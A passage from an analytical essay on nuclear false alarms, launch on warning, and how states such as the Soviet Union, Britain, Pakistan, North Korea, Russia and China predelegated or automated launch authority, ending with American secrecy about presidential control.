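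Meanwhile ten fighters took off, and so did the president's flying command post, without him on board. Accounts differ on whether, and how far, the nuclear forces raised their alert level. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised it. Gulf News, citing the *New York Times*, reported that missile bases went on a low-level alert. Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, wrote that bombers and missiles went on full alert, which is hard to reconcile with either other account.

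The best-known story about the false alarm of 9 November 1979 probably describes a later one. Robert Gates, a former staff member of the National Security Council, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed the calls on 9 November 1979, but according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, that alarm started shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball dates the calls to 3 June 1980, which fits much better because a false alarm did begin in the middle of that night.

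Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, found the reply insulting and thought the Soviets had reason to worry. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him.

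Press accounts blamed someone who had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD investigated for four months, and its commander, General James Hartinger, reported in a letter published by the National Security Archive that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials had refused for lack of money.

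### Twos in place of zeros

In March 1980 Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. The next alarms came from a faulty 46-cent chip, not test data. To check its telephone lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

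The first sign came on 28 May, when 2,020 missiles appeared on a Strategic Air Command screen for six seconds. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon 200. Its officers called NORAD, where nobody saw any missiles. Even so, within two minutes the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, a standard precaution against losing bombers on the ground.

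The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memorandum to Carter, gives the rest of the sequence. Six minutes after the first false display, the Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes, the war room's screens showed 200 submarine missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed. NORAD's screens never showed any of these missiles, because the data for those screens came by another route.

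Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and each post's display showed a different attack. The war room's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but convening it also triggered precautions. The Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Carter read a fact sheet about the incident two days later.

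Technicians changed the program to catch the error if it came back. It came back on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, but the change did not immediately identify the error. Bomber crews started their engines again, and their alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown told Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He also worried that repeated false alarms might cause somebody to ignore a real one.

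The Pentagon then made several repairs:

- NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added error checks and a display of what it was sending to the other posts.
- The Strategic Air Command told its controllers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.
- The command posts kept a voice line open so that officers could quickly overrule a false display.
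- NORAD opened a test center in Colorado Springs, physically separate from the warning computers, to develop and test its software.

These were sensible repairs to the faults that had just appeared. Brown warned Carter in July that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alarm. Investigators could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence reporting this.

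### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The two most famous later alarms happened on the Soviet and Russian side. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command center for Soviet warning satellites, south of Moscow, when the system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators traced the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that the satellite's sensors registered as rocket plumes.

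According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), only Petrov's doubt stopped the Soviets from launching. That is probably too strong. He had no authority to launch, and his superiors would have had several more minutes in which their radars detected no missiles. But if he had reported the attack as real, he would have started the procedures for retaliation at a time when, as American intelligence reviewers later concluded, Soviet leaders feared a first strike. Petrov had to judge before a second sensor could check the warning, so political reasoning mattered more than it had in Colorado.

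On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. On their screens the rocket resembled a missile fired from an American submarine, possibly one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. His aides activated his nuclear briefcase, and he conferred with his military chiefs. Within minutes the officers tracking the rocket saw that it was heading away from Russia.

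Yeltsin's is the only one of these cases in which an alarm reached the person who could order a launch. Specialists still disagree about how close he came. The alarm concerned a single rocket, during good relations with Washington, and he had little reason to hurry. But it happened even though Norway had given advance notice of the rocket, and a safeguard against computer faults would not have helped, because the radars were working properly and the object was real.

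### What the good endings can and cannot show

Hart and Goldwater concluded in 1980 that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to starting a nuclear war. They reasoned that the machines had produced false information but people had evaluated it correctly, and that starting bomber engines fell far short of ordering an attack. Brown similarly thought, after the November alarm, that the design placed "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Peter Huessy, a defense consultant writing in Warrior Maven, argues that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated and stresses that no missile attack conference had ever met.

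This is a good argument about what happened in 1979 and 1980, but it is weaker as an estimate of what would happen next time. If each serious alarm carries the same independent chance of ending in a launch, five alarms that all ended well are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a chance as high as 45 percent each. Nobody thinks the true figure was near that, but the reason is what we know about the safeguards, not the five good outcomes. Even the full 147 possible threats would rule out only a chance above about 2 percent, and most of those were not serious tests.

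The alarms also came in fairly quiet conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the officers' early skepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the two countries. Suppose that on any given day there is one chance in a hundred of a convincing false alarm and one chance in a million of a real attack. An officer who sees the alarm should then put the chance of an attack at about one in 10,000. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be one in a hundred, the officer should put it at about one in two after seeing the same alarm. A second, independent sensor that detected nothing would lower that estimate again, so independent sensors are most valuable in a crisis.

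Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made the more worrying case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He treated the alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in systems so complicated and tightly connected that small faults combine in unplanned ways. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been tenser, because officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous. He also thought the Pentagon blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid examining its own organization.

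Sagan had found an example from an actual crisis. On 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending, operators of a radar in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. A test tape had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. The warning was recognized as false when the predicted time of impact passed and nothing exploded. Waiting for that kind of evidence means riding out the attack, so a president who intends to launch before the first warhead lands cannot rely on it.

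The record on learning is mixed. NORAD launched fighters in November and none in June, so it had learned something. National Security Archive documents describe two lesser incidents in which simulated data was again mistaken for real data, and officers caught both errors at once. But the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1977–1980* reproduces a memorandum from Brzezinski's files that opposed an outside study of the warning system. Its author feared "debates we cannot win" and that "mathematicians, scientists and quacks" would turn the system into an "analysts' amusement park". This resembles the attitude Sagan described, though one memorandum doesn't show that the whole government shared it.

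Hart and Goldwater raised a problem that reassuring accounts tend to omit. The command posts were confused for some time after they had agreed that the June data were false, and the same officers might not have recognized a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Training people to doubt their screens makes them less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to dismiss a real attack, and launch on warning leaves little time to recover from either error.

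### Testing the president's part

None of these alarms shows what an American president would do, because none reached the point where a president had to decide. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg studied the question with a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, in which each participant plays the president. Officials report that sensors have detected missiles flying toward the United States, advisers present a short list of retaliatory strikes with estimates of the dead, and the participant has about 15 minutes to choose. In early trials with several dozen people, most ordered a nuclear strike.

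The result is suggestive, but the participants knew that nobody would die, which removed the strongest reason to hesitate. They were volunteers without a president's briefings, advisers or years in office. People who receive a list of strikes in an experiment may also assume that they are supposed to pick one. This is partly realistic, since a real president would also receive a short list of strikes from the officers who had prepared it. The simulation is better evidence of what the procedure encourages than of how often a president would launch.

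### Why the missiles stayed on alert

The posture outlasted the Cold War. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert, along with missiles already due for retirement. In 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, but crews could reverse this within minutes. The newer Minuteman missiles remained ready to launch.

As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that the high alert status of so many weapons might bring "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch". As president, Barack Obama issued guidance in 2013 that called the chance of a surprise disarming attack exceedingly remote. He told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. Neither changed the posture. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid conflict with the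 Pentagon.

The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out the Trump administration's nuclear policy, argued that taking missiles off alert would leave them vulnerable to a first strike and force the United States to rush to put them back on alert in a crisis. An enemy might mistake that rush for preparation to attack, and either side might see an advantage in moving first. Keeping the missiles always ready avoids sending that signal. Officials add that missiles on alert still need a presidential order to launch, and that an enemy has less reason to strike if it must expect the missiles to leave their silos before they are hit.

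The risk of a race back to alert is a serious argument for keeping the missiles ready, but a weaker one for launching them on warning. A president could keep every Minuteman on alert while removing the war plan's option to fire before impact. Crews would then have no alert status to restore in a crisis, and an enemy would see no change. The United States would lose the uncertainty that Reagan valued in his directive, and it might lose many of its silo missiles in a war. Whether avoiding those losses is worth the risk of a mistaken launch depends largely on how much the silo missiles add to the submarines, which would survive anyway.

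Critics have kept making this argument, Blair for decades. One of his studies, for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, was so highly classified that the National Security Archive has not found a copy. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official during the alarms of 1979 and 1980, later cited them in arguing that the country should retire all its silo missiles. His proposal would remove both the reason to launch on warning and the ability to do so. It would also require Congress and the Air Force to give up missiles they are paying to replace with a new model, the Sentinel.

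The false alarms did little to change officials' minds. Brzezinski's cover note to Carter in 1979 reported Brown's conclusion that the system "has been vindicated" because people had contained and corrected the errors. By that reasoning, only an alarm that ended badly could count against the posture. The Department of Defense's 2024 report on nuclear strategy kept the option to launch on warning and kept forces on alert, eleven years after Obama had asked planners to reduce the option's role.

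## How other nuclear states shared, automated or hurried the decision

Governments outside the United States also feared decapitation and the loss of their weapons on the ground. Some of their arrangements went further than the American ones, though most are less well documented.

### Soviet warheads in Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba that could reach the United States. It also sent 98 smaller nuclear warheads to fight off an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. American intelligence detected none of the 98 smaller warheads during the crisis.

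As far as historians know, Soviet commanders in Cuba could not fire the long-range missiles without codes from Moscow. They could fire the tactical weapons, but it is disputed whether they had permission. On 8 September the Defense Ministry drafted an order, much like Eisenhower's instructions, allowing them to use these weapons if the United States attacked and they could not reach Moscow. The defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it, and the Archive thinks Khrushchev probably had not approved it. But General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given the commanders the same instructions orally before they left for Cuba, and other veterans supported his account.

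*Warsaw Pact*, an article on nuclear operations in the Soviet alliance, presents the opposing view that General Issa Pliyev, the commander in Cuba, never had authority during the crisis to order the use of either the medium-range or the tactical missiles.

Both sides can claim support from Malinovsky's cable to Pliyev of 27 October, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), which uses code names for both men. Malinovsky wrote, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited" from using nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. The Archive reads this as indirect evidence that field commanders believed they could use them, since otherwise Moscow would have had little reason to worry. But the word "confirm" suggests that a ban already existed. On 22 October Malinovsky had told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with his combined forces, but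 had excluded the missile units and all nuclear warheads. The later cable may therefore repeat an order that was five days old, which would make it weak evidence of what the commanders had heard before they sailed.

The veterans' testimony makes some oral permission plausible, but after 22 October Pliyev had written orders against it. The Archive still thinks Soviet troops would very likely have fired tactical weapons in their first salvo if Americans had landed. An invasion might well have cut Pliyev's link with Moscow, and officers under bombardment could have acted on what they had heard in the summer.

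Soviet leaders then tightened their control. They had planned to leave the tactical warheads in Cuba and eventually hand them to the Cubans. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy, changed his mind after Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba should keep its nuclear weapons. Mikoyan told Castro that an "unpublished law" forbade the transfer, but he had probably invented the law. The warheads left on 1 December.

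### Perimeter

In 1959 Khrushchev remarked that Soviet rockets would "fire automatically". The Soviet Union first tested a somewhat similar system in 1984. By then Soviet leaders feared a surprise strike on Moscow, and the satellites meant to warn them had produced the false alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983. Engineers called the system Perimeter, and it later became known abroad as the Dead Hand.

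Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes the account by the journalist David Hoffman, whose 2009 book *The Dead Hand* is the standard work on it. The procedure had these steps:

1. A higher authority who feared an attack switched the system on, which gave a preliminary permission to launch.
2. Duty officers went to a deep underground bunker, inside a hardened concrete globe.
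3. The system checked for evidence, including seismic evidence, of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
4. It also checked whether the bunker had lost all communication with the leadership.
5. If the leaders had given permission and both checks were positive, the duty officers could launch special command rockets.
6. The command rockets transmitted a launch signal in flight to the nuclear missiles still in their silos.

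Perimeter was therefore predelegation triggered by a machine. The leader granted the authority in advance, as Eisenhower had, but sensors detected whether his conditions had been met. Eisenhower's Atlantic commander had to judge for himself whether Washington had been destroyed, whereas the Soviet crew got that answer from equipment and had almost no way to check it.

The crew still had to launch the command rockets, which was a safeguard if they were willing to refuse. But they would have been junior officers in a sealed bunker, with nobody to ask and instruments indicating that their country was under nuclear attack. Neither check identified an attacker. If Soviet leaders had switched the system on in a crisis and a Soviet warhead had then exploded by accident at a communications center near Moscow, the crew's instruments might have shown an explosion followed by a loss of communications.

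Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, defended it as a way to avoid launching on warning. A leader who saw an ambiguous alarm could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the alarm was real and he died. The argument is strong, but it depends on the leader trusting Perimeter more than his radars and remembering to switch it off.

Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic the system was. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the missile forces, told American interviewers in the early 1990s that in a crisis it would launch everything automatically, even if all the leaders were dead. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told them that engineers had designed a fully automatic version but the head of the General Staff had rejected it. Hoffman's account, which places officers in the bunker, fits Surikov's. Press reports still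 tend to follow Korobushin. The Moscow Times (2020), for example, cited reports of a system that "would automatically" launch missiles. Surikov's version seems more likely because it explains why both stories exist, but Russia has released no design document that would settle the question.

Whether Perimeter still works is also uncertain. Defense Minister Igor Rodionov warned President Yeltsin in January 1997 that nobody could guarantee the reliability of Russia's nuclear control systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 2018 that Perimeter was functioning and had even been improved, but Warrior Maven points out that he didn't explain what he meant by either word. Yesin would also have known that Russia benefits if others believe Perimeter exists. The original command rockets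 were modified SS-17 missiles, a type Russia retired in the 1990s, so a working system would need newer ones. In November 2020 Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control however modern it already was, which is consistent with a renewed Perimeter but doesn't prove there is one. Some American writers have proposed that the United States build something similar.

### Britain's sealed letters

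Soviet missiles were close enough to reach Britain within minutes, and one attack could kill the prime minister and every likely deputy. The historians Stephen Twigge and Len Scott found in British files that by the autumn of 1962 the head of RAF Bomber Command, which flew Britain's nuclear bombers, could order retaliation on his own responsibility. He could do so only if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he had failed to reach the prime minister or a deputy. The British arrangement was close to the American provision on retaliation but had no equivalent of Eisenhower's provision on attacks against forces abroad.

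The Royal Navy took over the main nuclear role from the bombers at the end of the 1960s. A missile submarine on patrol will probably survive an attack on Britain, but its captain may never hear from London again. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter by hand to the captain of each of the four submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The captain opens it only if he concludes, after a series of checks, that the British state no longer functions. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one check was whether BBC Radio 4 was still broadcasting.

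No outsider knows what any letter contains. Accounts usually describe four choices: ordering the captain to retaliate, ordering him not to, telling him to use his own judgment, or putting the submarine under an ally's command. With either of the first two, the prime minister has decided in advance, and the captain only has to judge whether the moment has come. If the letter leaves the decision to the captain, he has full authority over the weapons, more than Eisenhower gave anyone, because no superior is left to revoke it.

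Britain also relied on its officers more than the United States did. The BBC reported in 2007 that until 1998 the air force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock. The submarines have no lock that needs a code from London. In the 1960s the Navy objected to such controls because they implied that senior officers might defy their orders. Several people aboard must cooperate to launch, but a captain and crew who agreed to do it could physically launch without the prime minister's authorization.

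Because the submarine faces no imminent attack, the captain can take days over his checks, which is an advantage the letters have over every arrangement built for speed.

### Pakistan's short-range missiles

Pakistan's difficulty resembles NATO's in West Germany. India has a much larger army, and its planners developed an idea known as Cold Start, a quick, limited armored attack to seize territory before Pakistan or outside powers could respond. In April 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometers, which the army presented as a deterrent to such attacks.

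A missile with that range has to be near the battlefield. If Indian tanks break through, they may overrun the launchers within hours, possibly while Indian forces are jamming the radios. Commanders who must wait for permission to fire may lose the weapons, but predelegation would let a commander start a nuclear war over a local defeat. Vipin Narang, an American political scientist, has argued that Pakistan's reliance on early nuclear use pushes it toward delegating authority. Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who served in the office that manages the arsenal, has written that partial predelegation could become operationally necessary in war.

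Pakistani officials deny that they have delegated anything and say that the National Command Authority, a body of civilian and military leaders headed by the prime minister, keeps control of every weapon, including the short-range ones. No Pakistani order like those the National Security Archive obtained in Washington has become public, so outsiders are inferring delegation from the Nasr missile itself. That inference is reasonable but unproven. Pakistan could have built the Nasr mostly to make India fear delegation, and could keep the warheads in central storage until very late in a crisis, though the missiles might then not be ready in the kind of war they were built for.

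Recent events are consistent with the official version but don't confirm it. On 10 May 2025, during four days of fighting with India, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defense minister later said no meeting had taken place. That November a constitutional amendment created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander from the army on the recommendation of the army's chief. The amendment changes who manages the weapons, and its public text does not describe any advance authority to use them.

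### North Korea's law and constitution

North Korea published the kind of arrangement that other states concealed. Its law of September 2022 put the nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, the Russian news agency TASS reported. But if an attack endangered the command system, the law called for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under an operation plan "decided in advance". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a response to the threat of a decapitation strike, which South Korea and the United States had simulated in joint exercises.

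"Automatically" does not necessarily mean that a machine would order the strike. Ankit Panda, a specialist on North Korean weapons, suggested that a senior official might be tasked with authorizing strikes if Kim died, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. The reference to a plan also suggests that officers would carry out orders prepared beforehand. There is no public evidence that North Korea has sensors comparable to Perimeter's.

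The trigger is more worrying. Eisenhower's retaliation orders required a confirmed nuclear attack and a complete loss of contact with the president. North Korea's law requires only that an attack put the command system "in danger". The attack could be conventional, and Kim Jong Un could be alive and reachable. A few conventional missiles fired at a headquarters in Pyongyang could meet the condition, as could a strike aimed at something else nearby. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, noted that automation at lower levels of authority raises the danger of instability in a crisis.

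North Korea revised its constitution on 23 March 2026. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture*, the old article made Kim supreme commander without mentioning nuclear weapons, while the new Article 89 gives him command over the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organization. Kim appoints the members of that body, according to Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*.

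In May much of the world's press reported this as a new constitutional rule on automatic launch. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) is typical. The reports confused the constitution with the nuclear law, which contains the automatic clause in the same wording as in 2022. Article 89 has no such clause. *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (Kwon, 2026) quoted the scholar Park Won-gon, who said more cautiously that the framework could let a nuclear response go ahead even if Kim were unable to decide. In November North Korea posted the constitution on one of its websites, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* confirmed that the official version includes the power to delegate.

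Like the line Eisenhower added to his security policy in 1956, Article 89 establishes that a leader may predelegate without revealing whether he has.

Bulin thinks North Korea probably amended its constitution because American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. The timing fits that explanation of the amendment, but the automatic clause is more than three years older than either event. Kim already feared decapitation, and these events must have strengthened that fear.

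The kind of force Kim is building may also lead to some delegation. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, puts the arsenal at roughly 60 to 100 weapons and describes repeated drills of tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airfields, ports and command posts. The drills include checking that orders are genuine, which suggests that the units still expect an order from above. Having many short-range weapons in a fast war would create the same pressure to delegate as in Pakistan.

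### Russia's conditions for launch

At a conference in Sochi in October 2018, Putin said that Russia had no provision for a preventive strike and would use nuclear weapons only once its warning system had confirmed that missiles were heading for its territory. He said an aggressor should know that retaliation was inevitable, and that Russians would go to heaven as martyrs. This policy is launch on warning. Russian officers' term for it translates roughly as "retaliatory-meeting strike", because the two sides' missiles would pass each other in flight.

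The current official text is the *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, which Putin approved on 19 November 2024. It leaves the decision to the president and lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible:

- Russia has reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking it or its allies.
- An enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies, or against Russian forces or facilities abroad.
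- An enemy's actions against critical state or military sites would disrupt a nuclear response.
- Conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus critically threatens their sovereignty or territorial integrity.
- Russia has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross its border.

The 2020 version had nothing like the fifth condition, which extends the logic of warning from ballistic missiles to drones and cruise missiles. A large ballistic missile attack on Russia would almost certainly be nuclear, but Ukraine was already firing drones and cruise missiles with conventional warheads at Russia. Radar can't show what kind of warhead a cruise missile carries. The Russian president has more time to decide than with ballistic missiles, because most of these weapons are slow and the text requires them to cross the border first.

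Russia's doctrine does not require a launch when one of its conditions is met. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. The 2020 doctrine listed attacks on sites needed for a nuclear response among the conditions for nuclear use, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The conditions are better understood as a warning to others and a claim of freedom to act than as a procedure like Perimeter's.

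### China and the early-warning counterstrike

For about half a century China did not share, automate or hurry the decision to launch. It built about two hundred warheads, kept them apart from its missiles, and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so early warning had little value to it.

The Pentagon says this is changing. Its *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) judges that in 2024 China "probably made progress" toward an early-warning counterstrike, which the Pentagon regards as similar to launch on warning. It reports that Chinese infrared satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center in three to four minutes. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel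 missiles, which can launch quickly.

Defence24's *Launch on warning: How China is rewriting its nuclear doctrine* (2026) cites a 2025 study for a Pentagon agency by the American scholars David Logan and Phillip Saunders. They concluded that China had what it needed to launch on warning: sensors, forces that can fire within minutes, and a command chain able to decide in time. Part of the missile force now stays on constant alert. Since late 2022 the force's newspaper has used the slogan "duty is battle" for ordinary peacetime shifts.

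China still has only an estimated three to five warning satellites, and losing one could blind the system. Its radars reportedly have a range of about 4,000 kilometers. A warhead traveling at about 7 kilometers a second covers that distance in under ten minutes, so a leader who waits for radar to confirm a satellite alert has less than ten minutes to decide, send the order and launch the missiles. By American timings from the 1970s, sending the order, turning the keys and flying clear took ten minutes even with fast crews. Unless Chinese procedures are considerably quicker, the leader would have to choose between losing the silos and acting on the satellites alone, with no second kind of sensor to expose a false alarm.

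China does not confirm the Pentagon's account. When reporters asked about the loaded silos, Lin Jian of the Foreign Ministry did not address the details and accused Washington of creating a "pretext" for upgrading its own arsenal (The Edge Singapore). In June 2026 the Defense Ministry's spokesperson, Chen Xi, called Chinese policy "stable, consistent and predictable" and repeated that China will never use nuclear weapons first and keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires (Mahmud, 2026, *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion*).

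Launch on warning is compatible in principle with a pledge of no first use. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by China's Academy of Military Sciences, held that China could launch after confirming that enemy missiles were on their way and before they exploded. Such a launch would be retaliation if the warning were correct, but if it were false, China would have struck first without intending to, despite its pledge. A false alarm could not have caused this under the older practice of waiting for the missiles to explode.

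The reasons for China's change are also disputed. Many in Washington see a rush for parity with the United States. Zhang (2026) draws on Chinese sources in *China's Nuclear Buildup* to argue instead that the size and shape of the force have always followed leaders' judgments about who the main adversary is. A force built against the Soviet Union in the 1980s no longer looked sufficient against the United States. This explains the growth of the force better than the move toward faster launch, because China could also protect extra missiles by hiding them on trucks or putting them to sea, and it does both.

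Fears about AI may now be adding to the hurry. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation of more than 100 Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Others worry that AI will help American forces find and destroy Chinese missiles. These are researchers' forecasts, and the investigation did not establish that any AI system can locate China's mobile launchers. American fears in the 1970s that missile silos were vulnerable also rested partly on forecasts.

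### Which pressure led to which arrangement

| State | Main fear | Arrangement | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces in Cuba, 1962 | An invasion that cut the link to Moscow | Unsigned predelegation, possibly given orally | Local commanders |
| Soviet Union, from the mid-1980s | Decapitation | Perimeter | A duty crew, after a leader's permission and two machine checks |
| Britain, 1962 | The death of the prime minister and deputies | Predelegation | The head of Bomber Command |
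| Britain today | The same | Sealed letters | A submarine captain |
| Pakistan, since 2011 | Indian tanks overrunning its forces | Short-range missiles, with delegation disputed | Officially, the National Command Authority |
| North Korea, since 2022 | Decapitation | Strike plan fixed in advance, and since 2026 a constitutional power to delegate | Probably officials whom Kim appoints |
| Russia today | Loss of missiles and command posts | Launch on warning | The president |
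| China today | Loss of silos and other missiles | Reported early-warning counterstrike | The top leadership |

States delegated launch authority when they feared an attack would kill their leader, and they hurried the decision when they feared it would destroy their missiles. Weapons near the front line also created pressure to delegate, even when the leader was safe, as in West Germany. The pattern holds for democracies and dictatorships alike, which is surprising in Kim's case. An officer with authority to launch is a potential danger to a dictator, so Kim has more reason than a British prime minister to keep that authority to himself. He may have decided that foreign missiles are the greater threat, or he may have announced the delegation without giving anyone the authority, since the announcement alone could deter an attack on him.

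China is the main exception. Its missiles were more vulnerable in the 1970s than they are now, but it planned to ride out an attack. Launch on warning became possible only when China had satellites, solid-fuel missiles and the money for both. Britain, by contrast, gave up its last nuclear bombs in 1998. All its remaining nuclear weapons are on submarines, so it has had nothing to gain since then by launching on warning.

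Leaders under pressure did not always loosen control. Khrushchev apparently did not approve the September order while the invasion it was meant for was only a possibility. When invasion looked imminent in October, Moscow flatly prohibited the commanders from using nuclear weapons without its approval, even though the argument for delegation was then strongest.

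## Was presidential control ever as strict as its reputation?

North Korea published its plan for a nuclear strike without its leader, but the United States kept its own plan secret for decades while presidents and officials told the public that the president alone controlled the weapons.

### How the secret came out

In spring 1983 the historian David Alan Rosenberg mentioned the advance authorizations in "The Origins of Overkill", an article on early American nuclear strategy. Burr calls it perhaps the earliest published reference to predelegation. Rosenberg was probably the first historian to publish on the subject, though newspapers had reported Ellsberg's claims six years before. Blair's book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* followed in 1993, and the National Security Archive asked the government for Eisenhower's instructions the same year.

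The first release, in March 1998, contained 18 documents by the Los Angeles Times' count, many of them heavily censored. The Archive published the general instructions in 2001, about 42 years after Eisenhower approved them, and the notes of Johnson's 1968 meeting in 2012. It obtained them by appealing to a panel of officials from several agencies, which can overrule a department that wants to keep a document secret.

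In the meantime, Johnson had told voters in Seattle that he alone controlled nuclear weapons, and a retired admiral had told Congress that he seriously doubted Eisenhower had delegated his authority so broadly. Many people in the government knew little more. According to Burr, even people who wrote top secret studies of the command system's weaknesses could not discuss the authorizations. An official could therefore read a classified study of how the United States would retaliate after losing its president without learning who had permission to retaliate.

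This secrecy had a strategic drawback. Moscow would have had less reason to kill the president if it had known that several generals could retaliate without him.

### The case that it was a public story

The main evidence that presidential control was largely a story for the public comes from Ellsberg and Blair, who had both seen the system from the inside. Ellsberg met an officer at a Pacific base who believed he could order his aircraft into action on his own authority, and Blair described missile locks whose codes were set to all zeros.

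Knight-Boyle cites a finding by Jeffrey Lewis and Bruno Tertrais that the head of NORAD kept advance authority to use low-yield nuclear weapons for air defense until 1992. If so, the claim that only the president could order nuclear use was untrue for 36 years after Eisenhower's first authorization. The crew of a missile submarine that had lost contact with its commanders could physically launch its missiles until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded devices to submarine missiles.

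The rule also had a weaker legal basis than officials implied. Truman's White House declared that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb". But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the weapons in civilian custody without specifying anything about their use, according to the President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. Wellerstein told Smithsonian Magazine that the system built under Kennedy also rested on directives, many of them secret, rather than laws, so policy "can change fairly dramatically from administration to administration". A president could change such a rule by secret memorandum, as Eisenhower did.

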